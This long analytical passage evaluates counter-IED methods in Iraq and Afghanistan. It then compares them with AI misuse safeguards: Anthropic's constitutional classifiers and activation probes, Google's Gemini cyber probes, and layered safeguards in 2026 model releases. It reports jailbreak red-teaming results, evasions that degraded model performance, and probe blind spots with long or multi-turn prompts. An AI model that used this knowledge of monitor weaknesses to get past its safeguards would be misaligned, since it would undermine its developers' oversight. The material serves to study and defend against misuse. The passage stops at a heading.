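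The National Academies' *Predicting Improvised Explosive Device Activities* records a workshop at which researchers and officials discussed what such data could support. They were not optimistic about video. Software could pick out number plates and faces, but it was worse at tracking events and sometimes had difficulty recognising even an IED blast, so it is unlikely to notice someone digging beforehand. Participants also pointed out that constant surveillance mostly records people going about their day, and that an attack may differ only slightly from this normal activity.

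Alfred Hero, a signal processing specialist at the University of Michigan, explained that detecting an anomaly requires a reliable description of what is normal, but normal activity in a town never stays the same for long. He compared it to internet traffic, whose volume is never exactly the same twice. A detection model therefore has to keep learning while it is in use. However, a model that adjusts too readily may come to treat a slow build-up of hostile activity as normal.

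The workshop produced no detection rates or false-alarm rates for change detection or wide-area surveillance, but its participants' complaints about noise suggest that false alarms were the main obstacle. Although the aircraft could cover far more ground than a foot patrol, people still had to decide what mattered. In 2010 Oates expected to send about 800 analysts to the war zone over the following year to help commanders understand the enemy's networks and to make the data usable. A more recent approach combines several sensors on the ground and in the air. The U.S. Army's *The C5ISR Center uses AI, ML to transform countermine operations* describes a team at Fort Belvoir demonstrating drones, four-legged robots and mine detectors working together.

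### Predicting the next attack from the last ones

If bombers return to places where they have succeeded, recent attacks help predict where the next ones will happen. Near-repeat models estimate this risk by treating each attack as raising the chance of another nearby for a limited time, much as one burglary on a street often precedes others within weeks. A commander could use these estimates to decide which road to clear first.

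Some IED attacks are easy to predict. Trebbi and colleagues found that almost all the recorded IED events in Afghanistan took place in the south and east, with heavy concentrations in Helmand and Kandahar, and that attacks followed the fighting season. A model could therefore score well by forecasting bombs in Helmand in July, which commanders would already expect. To be useful to a clearance team, it would have to predict better than a simple rule, such as returning to wherever bombs exploded last month. Its forecasts would also have to include an estimate of how many harmless stretches the team must search for each bomb it finds.

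Workshop participants gave several reasons why a model might fail that test. Hero warned that a model with too many adjustable parameters can appear to fit any set of data and still be inaccurate, so researchers have to test it on similar data that they did not use to build it. Participants also noted that a bomb may lie in the ground long before it explodes. The date of the explosion is then a poor guide to when the bomber planted it, which is the timing a near-repeat model depends on.

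Records of finds are also biased toward the roads that troops search. If a forecast leads teams to search one road and neglect others, they will find more bombs there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. Bombers also respond to what they see. The mathematician Jonathan Farley described a theory in which the defender's visible deployments help determine where the attacker goes next. A forecast that changes where patrols drive may therefore turn out wrong because the bomber gave up, which could be a success, or because he only moved to the next road, which could be a failure.

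Many participants could not have run the test anyway, because the data were classified or otherwise unavailable to them. They proposed that the military release a sanitised dataset and hold part of it back to judge a competition between models. The workshop's closing themes listed what researchers still lacked, including usable data and ways to handle gaps and noise. On that evidence, predicting attacks from past ones was a reasonable research programme at the time, but not yet reliable enough to risk a convoy on.

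### Training soldiers to notice

The workshop's participants thought that people were the best anomaly detectors available for some kinds of data. Kathleen Kiernan, who spoke there about law enforcement, said that police officers use the abbreviation JDLR, for "just doesn't look right". She added that many of the soldiers who were best at avoiding IEDs in Iraq had been police officers. The military tried both to train people to notice anomalies and to identify those who were already good at it.

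The Marine Corps began its Combat Hunter training programme in 2007, partly in response to videos of a sniper killing Americans in Baghdad. The Marines had also noticed that some people were better than others at detecting both snipers and bombs. The course's three parts teach Marines to use binoculars and other optics well, to read tracks and disturbances on the ground, and to read people's behaviour. In each part, they establish what is normal for the place, look for departures from it and decide what to do before anything happens, or "left of bang".

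*Border Hunter Research Technical Report* (Fautua and Schatz, 2010) evaluated a 20-day version of the course for 43 soldiers, Border Patrol agents and other police. Scores on a written test of tracking rose from 27% to 76%, and on a test of reading behaviour from 32% to 84%. When trainees had to judge realistic situations, they improved significantly at tracking, but the gain in reading behaviour was too small to rule out chance. Observers also recorded better performance in field exercises.

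Kobus, Palmer and colleagues (2010), in *See, Assess, and Communicate*, first tried another test, using photographs, on about 40 Marines. The Marines looked at each picture for 45 seconds and then wrote down what they would report to headquarters. For one picture, the average number of plain descriptions, such as "5 children", fell from 7.15 before the training to 3.31 after it, while the number of interpretations that the scorers considered meaningful rose from 3.31 to 5.08.

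It is less clear whether they had learned to see more accurately. One picture in the later Border Hunter test shows a group of children outside a building. The accompanying explanation identifies them as lookouts and a boy chewing a pencil as their leader. That may be right, but they may also have been children playing in front of a camera. An intelligence analyst rated each answer by whether it gave insight into the scene or would lead to further questions. A confident mistake can score as well as a correct observation on that scale, so the test can't measure how many innocent people a graduate would report.

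The reviewers Fautua and Schatz cite also had reservations. One review found the science behind the course "often lacking, vaguely reviewed, or incorrect". Another noted that nobody had run a fully controlled study of whether the skills transferred to the field. Veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan praised the training highly, and their opinion deserves some weight, but they could not know how many bombs they had failed to notice.

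In their own, smaller experiment, Schweitzer and Davison taught 28 soldiers to search as trackers do and tested them before and after on general knowledge, photographs and a pit of earth with real traces in it. The soldiers improved on all but one measure. Schweitzer and Davison wanted searchers to find more signs of digging "whether they are from actual devices or hoaxes", which makes sense because a soldier has to stop in either case. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that a soldier is better at telling bombs from decoys.

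### Who spots bombs best

JIEDDO also paid for a study to identify the soldiers with a talent for this. It took 18 months and, according to a press report quoted on the blog Isegoria, cost $5.4 million. AFCEA's *Scientists Search for Soldiers' Sixth Sense* reports 700 participants, from the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps, while Leipold's *Study aims to identify IED detection experts* (2009) reports 800.

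The psychologist Jennifer Murphy and her team first gave a pilot group of about 300 people every test they could think of. They kept 14 of the tests, which measured traits such as eyesight, memory, intelligence and alertness. They then compared the results with five measures of skill at finding bombs. Participants looked for devices in photographs, a film and a video game, rated one another's ability, and walked an outdoor lane where the team had placed imitation IEDs.

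Experience, memory, attention and a background in hunting all mattered, while personality made little difference. A few people who had never deployed did remarkably well. Murphy describes walking the lane with participants who spotted devices that the researchers could hardly see even with the answer key in their hands, though she stresses that such people were extremely rare. According to the Isegoria report, people from tough city neighbourhoods also did well, and young men from the suburbs who liked video games tended to do worse.

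Murphy could not measure soldiers by how many bombs each had found in the war, because incident records seldom named the person who saw the bomb first. Even when they did, they didn't include how many chances that person had or how many bombs he missed. Her team's substitutes were sensible, but as she told AFCEA, researchers "can't put the fear of death into you". Neither AFCEA nor Leipold reports how often the best observers raised false alarms, which matters because a soldier who pointed at everything would find every imitation bomb on the lane.

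The Border Hunter researchers looked for similar traits in their 43 trainees and found none that predicted success. They plausibly attributed this to the small group and possible flaws in their test. Still, the two results together are weak evidence for choosing searchers by questionnaire.

### Knowing what is normal on one road

Oates reported that troops on foot with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog had the best detection rate, sometimes as high as 80%, against an overall average of about 50%. They also ran the greatest risk, because they had to work close to the bombs. The figures do not show how much the dog, the partner and the slow pace of a foot patrol each contributed to the higher rate. "Sometimes" suggests that 80% was better than usual even for these patrols.

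The local partner contributed knowledge of the place, which neither the dog nor the sensors could supply. A 2010 report by Major General Michael Flynn and colleagues, which Kobus and colleagues quote, describes local people as "far better than outsiders" at spotting insurgents and their bombs. Someone who lives there may know, for example, that a heap of stones was not there yesterday.

Soldiers could acquire some of this knowledge by travelling the same road every day, and in Murphy's study the people who noticed subtle changes had often done so. They could recognise the tread marks of their own vehicles and see where another vehicle had crossed them. For this reason, Command Sergeant Major Todd Burnett, JIEDDO's senior enlisted soldier, argued for keeping soldiers in the same area. Leipold writes that good clearance teams also removed rubbish and undergrowth from the roadside, which left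 fewer hiding places and made anything new stand out.

Telephone companies had built the same kind of baseline for each customer to detect fraud. Daryl Pregibon of Google told the National Academies workshop that they compared a customer's calls with a profile of that customer's past behaviour. This worked well because the company had a record of every call, although it often missed low-level fraud and people who opened new accounts to commit fraud. Pregibon thought detecting IED activity was clearly harder. An AI provider is closer to the telephone company than to the army, since every request passes through its servers, but it has no history to compare against when an account is new.

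Donovan Campbell, who led a Marine platoon in Ramadi in 2004, recalls a mission on which his men saw an obvious bomb in the middle of the road that turned out to be a decoy. One Marine spotted the real one in rubble a hundred metres away because a block looked "too symmetrical, too perfect". In Isegoria's *In Battle, Hunches Prove to Be Valuable* (2009), Campbell says nobody could have seen it without knowing "what rubble in that part of Iraq looks like". Such knowledge was hard to hand over when a unit went home. Murphy said most IED casualties occurred at the beginning and end of a soldier's tour, and attributed the early ones to soldiers still learning their surroundings.

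## Targeting the networks behind the bombs

When a search team found a bomb, its builder was still free to make another. The "attack the network" line of operation targeted bomb-makers and the people who paid them, supplied them and planted their bombs.

### The case for going after people

Barker (2016) sets out the case for targeting bomb networks in *Taking Down the Network*, a paper for the Canadian Forces College. He argues that training troops and defeating devices are both reactions, because they take effect only once somebody has placed a bomb. Getting "left of the boom", or acting before the explosion, means stopping the people who would place it.

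Barker adds that a network has more weak points than a device, because a group may have backups for some of its people and suppliers but not others. If every bomb in a district depends on one type of part from one source, closing that source could stop all of them from being made. Smaller disruptions at several points may also do more damage together than separately.

Under the NATO doctrine that Barker follows, troops can go beyond raids by addressing the grievances that bring in recruits or discrediting the group's figureheads. In one American model he describes, soldiers build relationships with local leaders, who provide information that leads to arrests, and the arrests make people more willing to talk. Metz, JIEDDO's director, described the aim at a briefing that Ann Roosevelt covered for Defense Daily, saying "tomorrow's got to be more risky than today" for anyone in a bomb network.

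The value of an arrest depends heavily on how soon the group can replace the person. Suppose a builder makes ten bombs a month and troops find half of them, so five explode. If the group needs three months to find another builder, his arrest prevents 15 explosions. Troops could match that only by finding every bomb for three months. If an apprentice takes over the next morning, the arrest prevents almost no explosions. An AI provider that bans a fraudster's accounts has the same problem if he can open new ones that afternoon.

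Some evidence suggests that skilled builders were hard to replace. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the bombs' winter decline in Afghanistan to the absence of the best builders, which would have mattered little if apprentices had been just as good. But winter changes other things too, and the builders came back in spring, so this is only weak evidence of what losing them permanently would do.

### From a device to a name

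The work started with a recovered bomb or its remains. Taking a device apart to preserve the evidence was riskier for the specialist than blowing it up from a distance. Barker describes three levels of examination. At the scene, a team made a basic assessment of the device and the tactics on both sides. A laboratory in the war zone then did more detailed forensic work, looking for similar devices and possible sources of the parts. Laboratories outside the war zone could analyse the electronics with help from other government departments, but this took much longer.

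JIEDDO lists fingerprints, DNA, tool marks and patterns of assembly among the traces examiners looked for. A pattern of assembly can link two bombs to one builder before anyone knows his name. A fingerprint can supply a name, but only if the print is already on file, for example from an earlier arrest. Even then, it shows only that the person touched the part, so he might be the shopkeeper who sold it.

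Analysts therefore needed other intelligence, such as informants' reports and aerial surveillance, to support the traces. In August 2006, JIEDDO set up a centre to combine these sources. The centre worked with more than 30 agencies and delivered over 10,000 analytical products. Commanders used such analysis to decide whom to raid, arrest or strike. What they learned from one operation helped them choose the next target, so a successful raid could lead to several more.

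JIEDDO also says that the centre's pattern analysts raised their accuracy in predicting events to more than 85%. That figure means little without a definition of a correct prediction, because some attacks were easy to forecast.

Mistakes about the network could do as much harm as mistakes about a device. Barker warns that Western analysts tend to look for hierarchies like their own, and that a group could set up a sham structure for them to find. He recommends bringing in civilian agencies and aid organisations, which start from different assumptions. Johnston (2012), in *Do Targeted Killings Work?*, argues that targeted operations are only as precise as the intelligence behind them, and he expected American intelligence in Iraq and Afghanistan to shrink as troops left.

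### Controls on components

Armies and governments also tried to stop bombers from getting parts. This works best when a part is scarce, but most parts were easy to find. Barker estimates that the materials for a simple bomb in Iraq cost around $30, and says that Afghan bombers relied on material common in a farming country.

Shell notes that the devices still became cheaper, and that IEDs caused a fertiliser shortage for Afghan farmers, presumably because of restrictions on its sale. If so, the controls harmed people who had nothing to do with the bombs.

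JIEDDO wanted to make bombing more expensive, but prices fell, so by that standard the controls failed. They may still have had some effect. Bombers may have turned to cheaper designs because the parts they preferred were harder to get, or prices might have fallen even further without restrictions.

### The 691 people killed or captured in Iraq

Shell reports that JIEDDO stepped up its support for operations against bomb-building networks in Iraq, and that these operations killed or captured 691 "high-value terrorists" over 18 months, or about 38 a month. In GAO's terms, this is an output measure. It doesn't show whether the networks could replace the people they lost.

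The label "high-value" also deserves some caution. In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) identified 137 drone strikes in Pakistan for which reports described a named target as a leader. Stanford University's Mapping Militants project, whose lists of leaders are compiled independently of strike reports, listed the target as a leader in only 45 of them. Rigterink points out that counterterrorism agencies have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of people they have killed. That doesn't show that JIEDDO exaggerated, but a similar check on its 691 would be useful.

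IED attacks in Iraq fell steeply during those 18 months, but the raids were not the only change. The surge increased the number of American troops by 15%. Attacks began to fall in June 2007, six months into the surge, and Shell dates the start of the Awakening to the same month. In the Awakening, Sunni tribesmen increasingly worked with American forces against the insurgency.

These changes also affected each other. More troops can carry out more raids. Tribesmen who join the American side may stop helping bombers, and they may also know where the builders live, so the Awakening may have led to some of the 691 captures and killings. To separate the effects, an analyst would need districts with many raids but no Awakening, and others where the tribes changed sides but there were few raids. Shell concedes that the effects are hard to separate, and says only that raids let American troops fight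 where they had the tactical advantage.

The journalist Bob Woodward gave targeting much more credit. According to The Nation's *The Secret Behind the Surge*, his book *The War Within* calls secret operations against key members of extremist groups "very possibly" the biggest factor in reducing the violence, ahead of the surge. But Woodward withheld the details as state secrets, so readers cannot check his judgement. The timing also raises doubt, because a passage quoted in The Nation's *Lethal High-Tech Counterinsurgency in Iraq* says that the operations began in about May 2006, more than a year before IED attacks dropped. The operations may have needed that year to become effective, or may have made little difference until the tribes changed sides.

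### Rivolo's study of attacks after a removal

A secret American study from the same period reached the opposite conclusion. Rex Rivolo, an analyst and former Air Force pilot, joined an intelligence cell at General Ray Odierno's Baghdad headquarters in 2007. The journalist Andrew Cockburn describes Rivolo's work in the American Empire Project's *The Kingpin Strategy* (2015). Rivolo listed 200 local insurgent leaders whom US forces had killed or captured between June and October 2007. Over the 30 days after each leader's death or capture, attacks rose by 40% within three kilometres of the leader's base and by 20% within five. Rivolo told Odierno that the strategy was counterproductive and should be re-evaluated.

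Cockburn's explanation is that the insurgents replaced their leaders immediately, usually with younger and more aggressive men who wanted to prove themselves. If he is right, the earlier example would result in a net increase in explosions instead of 15 prevented.

Rivolo had found something similar in the drug war. In the 1990s he studied cocaine prices in the United States while American agencies were pursuing the heads of the Colombian cartels. The price fell from roughly $80 to $60 a gram around the time of Pablo Escobar's downfall in 1993, and fell again after the arrests of the Cali cartel's leaders in 1995, though it should have risen if removing them had reduced supply. He attributed the declines to the breakup of a few large sellers into many competing ones. Insurgents don't compete for customers, so this explanation doesn't easily apply to them, and the drug study adds little support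 to the Iraqi one.

The 40% rise is striking because IED attacks were falling across Iraq at the time. It also seems too large to be explained by attacks moving a few streets. If attacks had been evenly spread before the removals, the two percentages would imply that attacks also rose by about 9% between three and five kilometres out, rather than shifting inward.

However, Cockburn describes no comparison with similar places where nobody removed a leader. American forces may have targeted leaders where fighting was already getting worse, so attacks would have risen anyway. A raid could also have been part of a larger operation that brought in more troops, giving insurgents more targets. And although 30 days is long enough to show revenge or a successor's eagerness, it is too short to show whether the group was weaker months later.

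Cockburn has described the sample in two ways. In 2015 he wrote of 200 leaders killed or captured, but Cockburn (2026), in *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy*, refers to "several hundred killings". The difference matters because captured leaders can be questioned. Rivolo's study gives serious reason to worry about the weeks after a raid, but it can't show that the whole campaign increased the number of attacks.

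Odierno later had a similar public disappointment. In 2010, after an operation killed leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq, he called their deaths potentially the most significant blow to the group since the insurgency began. Less than three weeks later, coordinated attacks killed more than 100 people across Iraq, according to Brookings' *Why Killing Enemy Leaders Rarely Works*.

### Research on removing leaders

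Political scientists have studied "decapitation", the removal of leaders, across many armed groups. Jenna Jordan's 2009 study covered 298 cases from 1945 to 2004. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, and only 17% of cases met this standard. Older, larger and religious groups were the most resistant. Groups that had not lost a leader were more likely to collapse than groups that had. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70% of the groups that had not lost a leader collapsed.

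In that comparison, long survival could lead to decapitation, rather than the other way round. A government has little time to find the leader of a group that falls apart in its first year, whereas a group that lasts for decades may lose several leaders. Counting each removal as a separate case also makes the success rate look low, because a group that survives four removals years apart and collapses after the fifth counts as four failures and one success.

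Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), tried to get around this by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. Governments choose when to attack a leader, but success often depends on luck. In 1916 American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and suffered only a minor illness. If success is largely a matter of chance, the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened after the successful ones had the leaders survived.

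Johnston found 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders in a sample of 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of the attempts succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year with a successful attempt than in a year with a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large because only about 9% of campaigns ended in a typical year. Insurgent attacks also fell, but only in the estimates that controlled for the region and the type of attempt. Johnston cautions that removing leaders is "not a silver bullet" and is more likely to help as part of a wider campaign.

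Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that Johnston had studied only top leaders, whose loss may do unusual damage, and that his data ended just before many more attempts to target leaders. She also wanted a comparison with groups that had never lost a leader. Johnston had already partly addressed this last point with a second analysis of more than 900 campaign-years, including years without any attempt. Successful removals were again associated with the end of campaigns, while failed attempts made no clear difference. The objection about top leaders is harder to answer, because most people in a bomb network rank lower, and Johnston left the middle ranks to future research.

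Rigterink also compared hits with misses, using drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015, but got a different result. Of the 45 strikes on recognised leaders, 15 killed the target. She compared how each group's attacks changed after a hit and after a miss, allowing for differences between groups and trends over time. In three of the six months after a strike, attacks were between 48% and 70% higher after a hit than after a miss. With only 15 hits, the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

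The two studies measure different things, which explains part of their disagreement. A group might attack more often for several months and still be closer to defeat. But Johnston found fewer attacks as well as shorter campaigns, so the findings still conflict. The studies also differ in that Rigterink looked only at drone strikes, while Johnston included captures.

Rigterink thinks the best explanation is a loss of control. Leaders often restrain their followers because they know that some attacks, especially on civilians, reduce public support for the group. A successor may be less able to enforce discipline, or may avoid contact with his men for fear of being the next target. In line with this, she found that hits were followed by more attacks on civilians, more unclaimed attacks, and more infighting.

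This explanation would fit Rivolo's local insurgent leaders, who gave orders. It applies less well to a bomb builder, who contributes skill rather than restraint. Removing him should reduce what the group can do without making the others harder to control. But after Hamas's chief bomb maker, Yahya Ayyash, was assassinated, four bus bombings killed more than 50 people. Jordan cites an account that attributes the bombings directly to the assassination. Hamas evidently had others who could build the bombs.

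How troops remove someone may matter too. Jordan's 2009 study found that arresting second-tier leaders worked better than killing them, possibly because prisoners provide intelligence. That is probably the most useful result for fighting bomb networks, since a captured bomb builder can identify his suppliers.

### Shell's verdict and the answers to it

Shell concludes that the US military was "no more successful against IEDs than it was against the insurgency itself". He dates the turning points to 2008 in Iraq and 2013 in Afghanistan, and attributes them mainly to a changed relationship between American troops and the local population. Bombings in Iraq declined along with the rest of the violence, while in Afghanistan the danger to Americans fell because Afghan forces took it on.

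Defenders of network targeting can reply that Shell is wrong to separate it from the Awakening. Barker's version of the strategy depends on winning over local leaders, so he could count the Awakening as the most effective attack on the network during the war. This is a reasonable reading of the doctrine, but it makes it hard to test whether network targeting works. If every improvement in relations with the population counts as network targeting, any success against the insurgency will count in its favour. This reading also gives little evidence about whether the forensic work and the raids were worth the effort.

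They can also say that the raids achieved JIEDDO's aim of increasing the bombers' risk. Shell agrees that counter-IED efforts had more success with risk than with cost. In a report on 2008, JIEDDO went further and said that the enemy had kept adapting except when operations against its networks disrupted it, though JIEDDO was hardly a neutral judge. A higher risk to bombers is useful only if it leads to fewer or less effective bombs, and it is very hard to tell from the evidence whether it did so in Iraq.

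Metz testified in September 2008 that insurgents had to place more than nine IEDs to cause one casualty, and he credited both this trend and the disruption of networks with making troops safer (Metz 2008). The ratio is a poor measure of network targeting, however, because arrests that halved the number of bombs would leave it unchanged if the remaining bombs were just as deadly. The number of bombs placed is a better measure, but in Iraq it fell for several reasons at once.

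Afghanistan is a rough comparison because American forces attacked networks there too, but Shell describes no national equivalent of the Awakening. IED events still rose steeply between 2009 and 2011, and Shell says attacks remained high after 2012. Barker concedes that NATO's approach had "mixed" results overall, but credits it with keeping the bombs from becoming even more lethal as they grew in number and size.

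The Afghan figures are evidence against the strongest version of Barker's argument, that removing the people behind the bombs is enough to stop the bombs. However, Afghan bomb builders had a refuge in Pakistan, and the surge of troops gave them more targets, so attacks might have risen faster without the raids.

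## Classifiers that check each AI conversation

Analysts mostly got the evidence for raids on bomb networks after a bomb had turned up. An AI provider can intervene earlier, during the conversation. The simplest way is to check each conversation separately with a classifier and block whatever the provider's policy forbids. Nearly everything the classifier checks is harmless, as it is for a clearance team, and in both cases someone has to wait for the check to finish.

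### Turning a written policy into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes in detail how to build a classifier that checks AI conversations. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that define permitted and forbidden categories of content. The paper's example on chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

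The researchers then use a language model with no refusal training to write training examples, which consist of requests in every category and answers to them. Software multiplies the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and applying known techniques for getting around safeguards. The researchers add harmless text so the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like. Finally, they fine-tune another language model on the labelled examples to predict the labels.

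A classifier built from a constitution covers a whole category of harm in many wordings and languages, so it resembles a jammer less than a filter trained on the wording of one fraud scheme does. It can still miss a kind of harm that no rule covers. But when a new threat appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

Sharma and colleagues use two classifiers. One checks the request before the model starts, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Checking only the complete answer would be easier, but users expect text to start appearing immediately.

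The software around the classifier also has to stop an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. During testing, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had beaten the system completely.

### Two versions, two sets of figures

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

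That version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a second one. It raised the share of ordinary Claude traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The system refused over 95% of a set of automated attacks with these classifiers and 14% without them.

The 3,000 hours of human testing and the 0.38 points therefore belong to different systems, though people can easily quote them as if one system had achieved both. Automated tests are useful, but they don't include a person trying to invent new attacks for a $15,000 reward.

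### A cheap check before a costly one

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that reduced the computation overall, although the first step alone increased it.

They first replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it, because some evasions look harmless when either is read alone. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to check all traffic and pass on about 10%. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

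A probe reuses computation that the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the text looks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one mid-sized model. A separate small language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

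| Anthropic's design | Added computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, on real traffic but without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can be wrong about most of the exchanges it passes on because the only consequence is a little more computing. Its misses matter more because, as in route clearance, no later step corrects them.

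For exchanges that go further, the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two external classifiers make more similar mistakes, so combining them helps less.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier design's 0.38%. However, their own rebuilt version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of the drop. Its main advantage is that it is cheaper to run. In 1,736 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses. The lower count is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to be sure that the rates differ.

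A small rate of wrong refusals matters more for agents than for chat, because an agent may send hundreds of requests in one task. Suppose a harmless task takes 200 requests, each with an independent chance of being wrongly refused. If that chance is 0.38%, about 53% of such tasks would be interrupted at least once. If it is 0.05%, about 10% would. In practice, wrong refusals probably cluster in a few sensitive subjects, so most tasks would be interrupted less often and some much more often.

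Evading the checks can also make the model less useful to an attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasions that worked against the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that a persistent attacker could look for an evasion that reduces the model's performance less.

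### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google has also put probes into the public version of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, which covers requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes check only the request, not the answer.

The main difficulty was prompt length. People who use a model for programming may paste in whole codebases, and some test prompts ran to about a million tokens. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over the entire prompt, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones, because many harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and 99,900 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.99 and the prompt passes. A searcher who judged a road by its average appearance could miss a bomb for the same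 reason.

At the other extreme, a probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design between the two, which averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This cut the misses in long prompts to 3% and the false alarms to 1.2%. Training a probe on long prompts gave a similar result but cost 22 times as much.

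Google's second stage is a general language model instructed to judge the prompt. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model decides the cases in between. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's system checks every suspicious exchange a second time. Google's system saves the cost of a second check on obvious attacks, but it can't correct a false alarm when the probe's score is very high.

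The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Kramár and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because requests that would help an attacker are hard to tell apart from those that security staff make every day. Their selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about security and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged more of the same material, 14% of the questions and 20% of the conversations, so the probe's simplicity doesn't explain its errors.

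These rates also depend on how Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error when they set the alarm threshold. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a security question. That is reasonable for a service whose users mostly don't work on security, but it means security testers get most of the wrong refusals.

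Better training could remove some of these errors. A classifier can learn to distinguish a question about how a famous break-in happened from a request to carry one out. But it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by their text when the words are identical. Suppose 990 security testers and ten thieves send the same request to scan a network. A classifier that reads only the request must refuse all 1,000 or none, however good it is. Its recall and false-positive rate on that request are therefore both 100% or both zero.

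The search for flaws that helps a company repair its code can also be the first step of an attack. One way AI companies have responded to this dual-use problem is to grade requests instead of forbidding a whole subject. Anthropic did not want to block all security work, so it trained the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 blocks the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5 but allows some searching for vulnerabilities. That change reflects a judgement about acceptable risk as much as any improvement in detection.

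A provider can also reduce the harm a false alarm does. When Fable 5's biology classifiers flag a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology and so gives less help to someone with bad intentions. Most people with an innocent question will still get a decent answer. A biologist who needs the stronger model gets less help, which Anthropic says it accepted because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

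Other measures depend on who is asking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it planned to give the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In November 2026 it announced a separate security model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which combines misuse detection with wider access for trusted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a biology model. Trust-based access uses evidence that the text of a request cannot supply. It also favours people who can prove their credentials, so a volunteer who maintains a charity's website may find it harder to get help than a large security firm.

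### Several layers around one model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers as an additional safeguard on top of training that makes the model itself better at refusing harmful requests. The model can also refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same request may therefore get a different answer depending on the account, which is one way to handle testers and thieves who use the same words. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use, but for harmful behaviour that the model starts itself, not for misuse by customers.

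GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. Its system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rates it Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biological and chemical threats. After finding that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how one layer of safeguards can make up for a weakness in another. It compared versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. In one test of biological misuse, an early version without the biology classifiers rarely refused, while all versions with the full set of safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

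The classifiers would have protected the public from that weakness, but they would also have hidden it from anyone testing only the finished product. Such a tester would have seen only refusals, even though one layer was barely working. Testers have to switch off each layer in turn to learn whether both work. Some published results are easy to misread because they come from tests with safeguards switched off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so its results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

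### Catching an agent at the right moment

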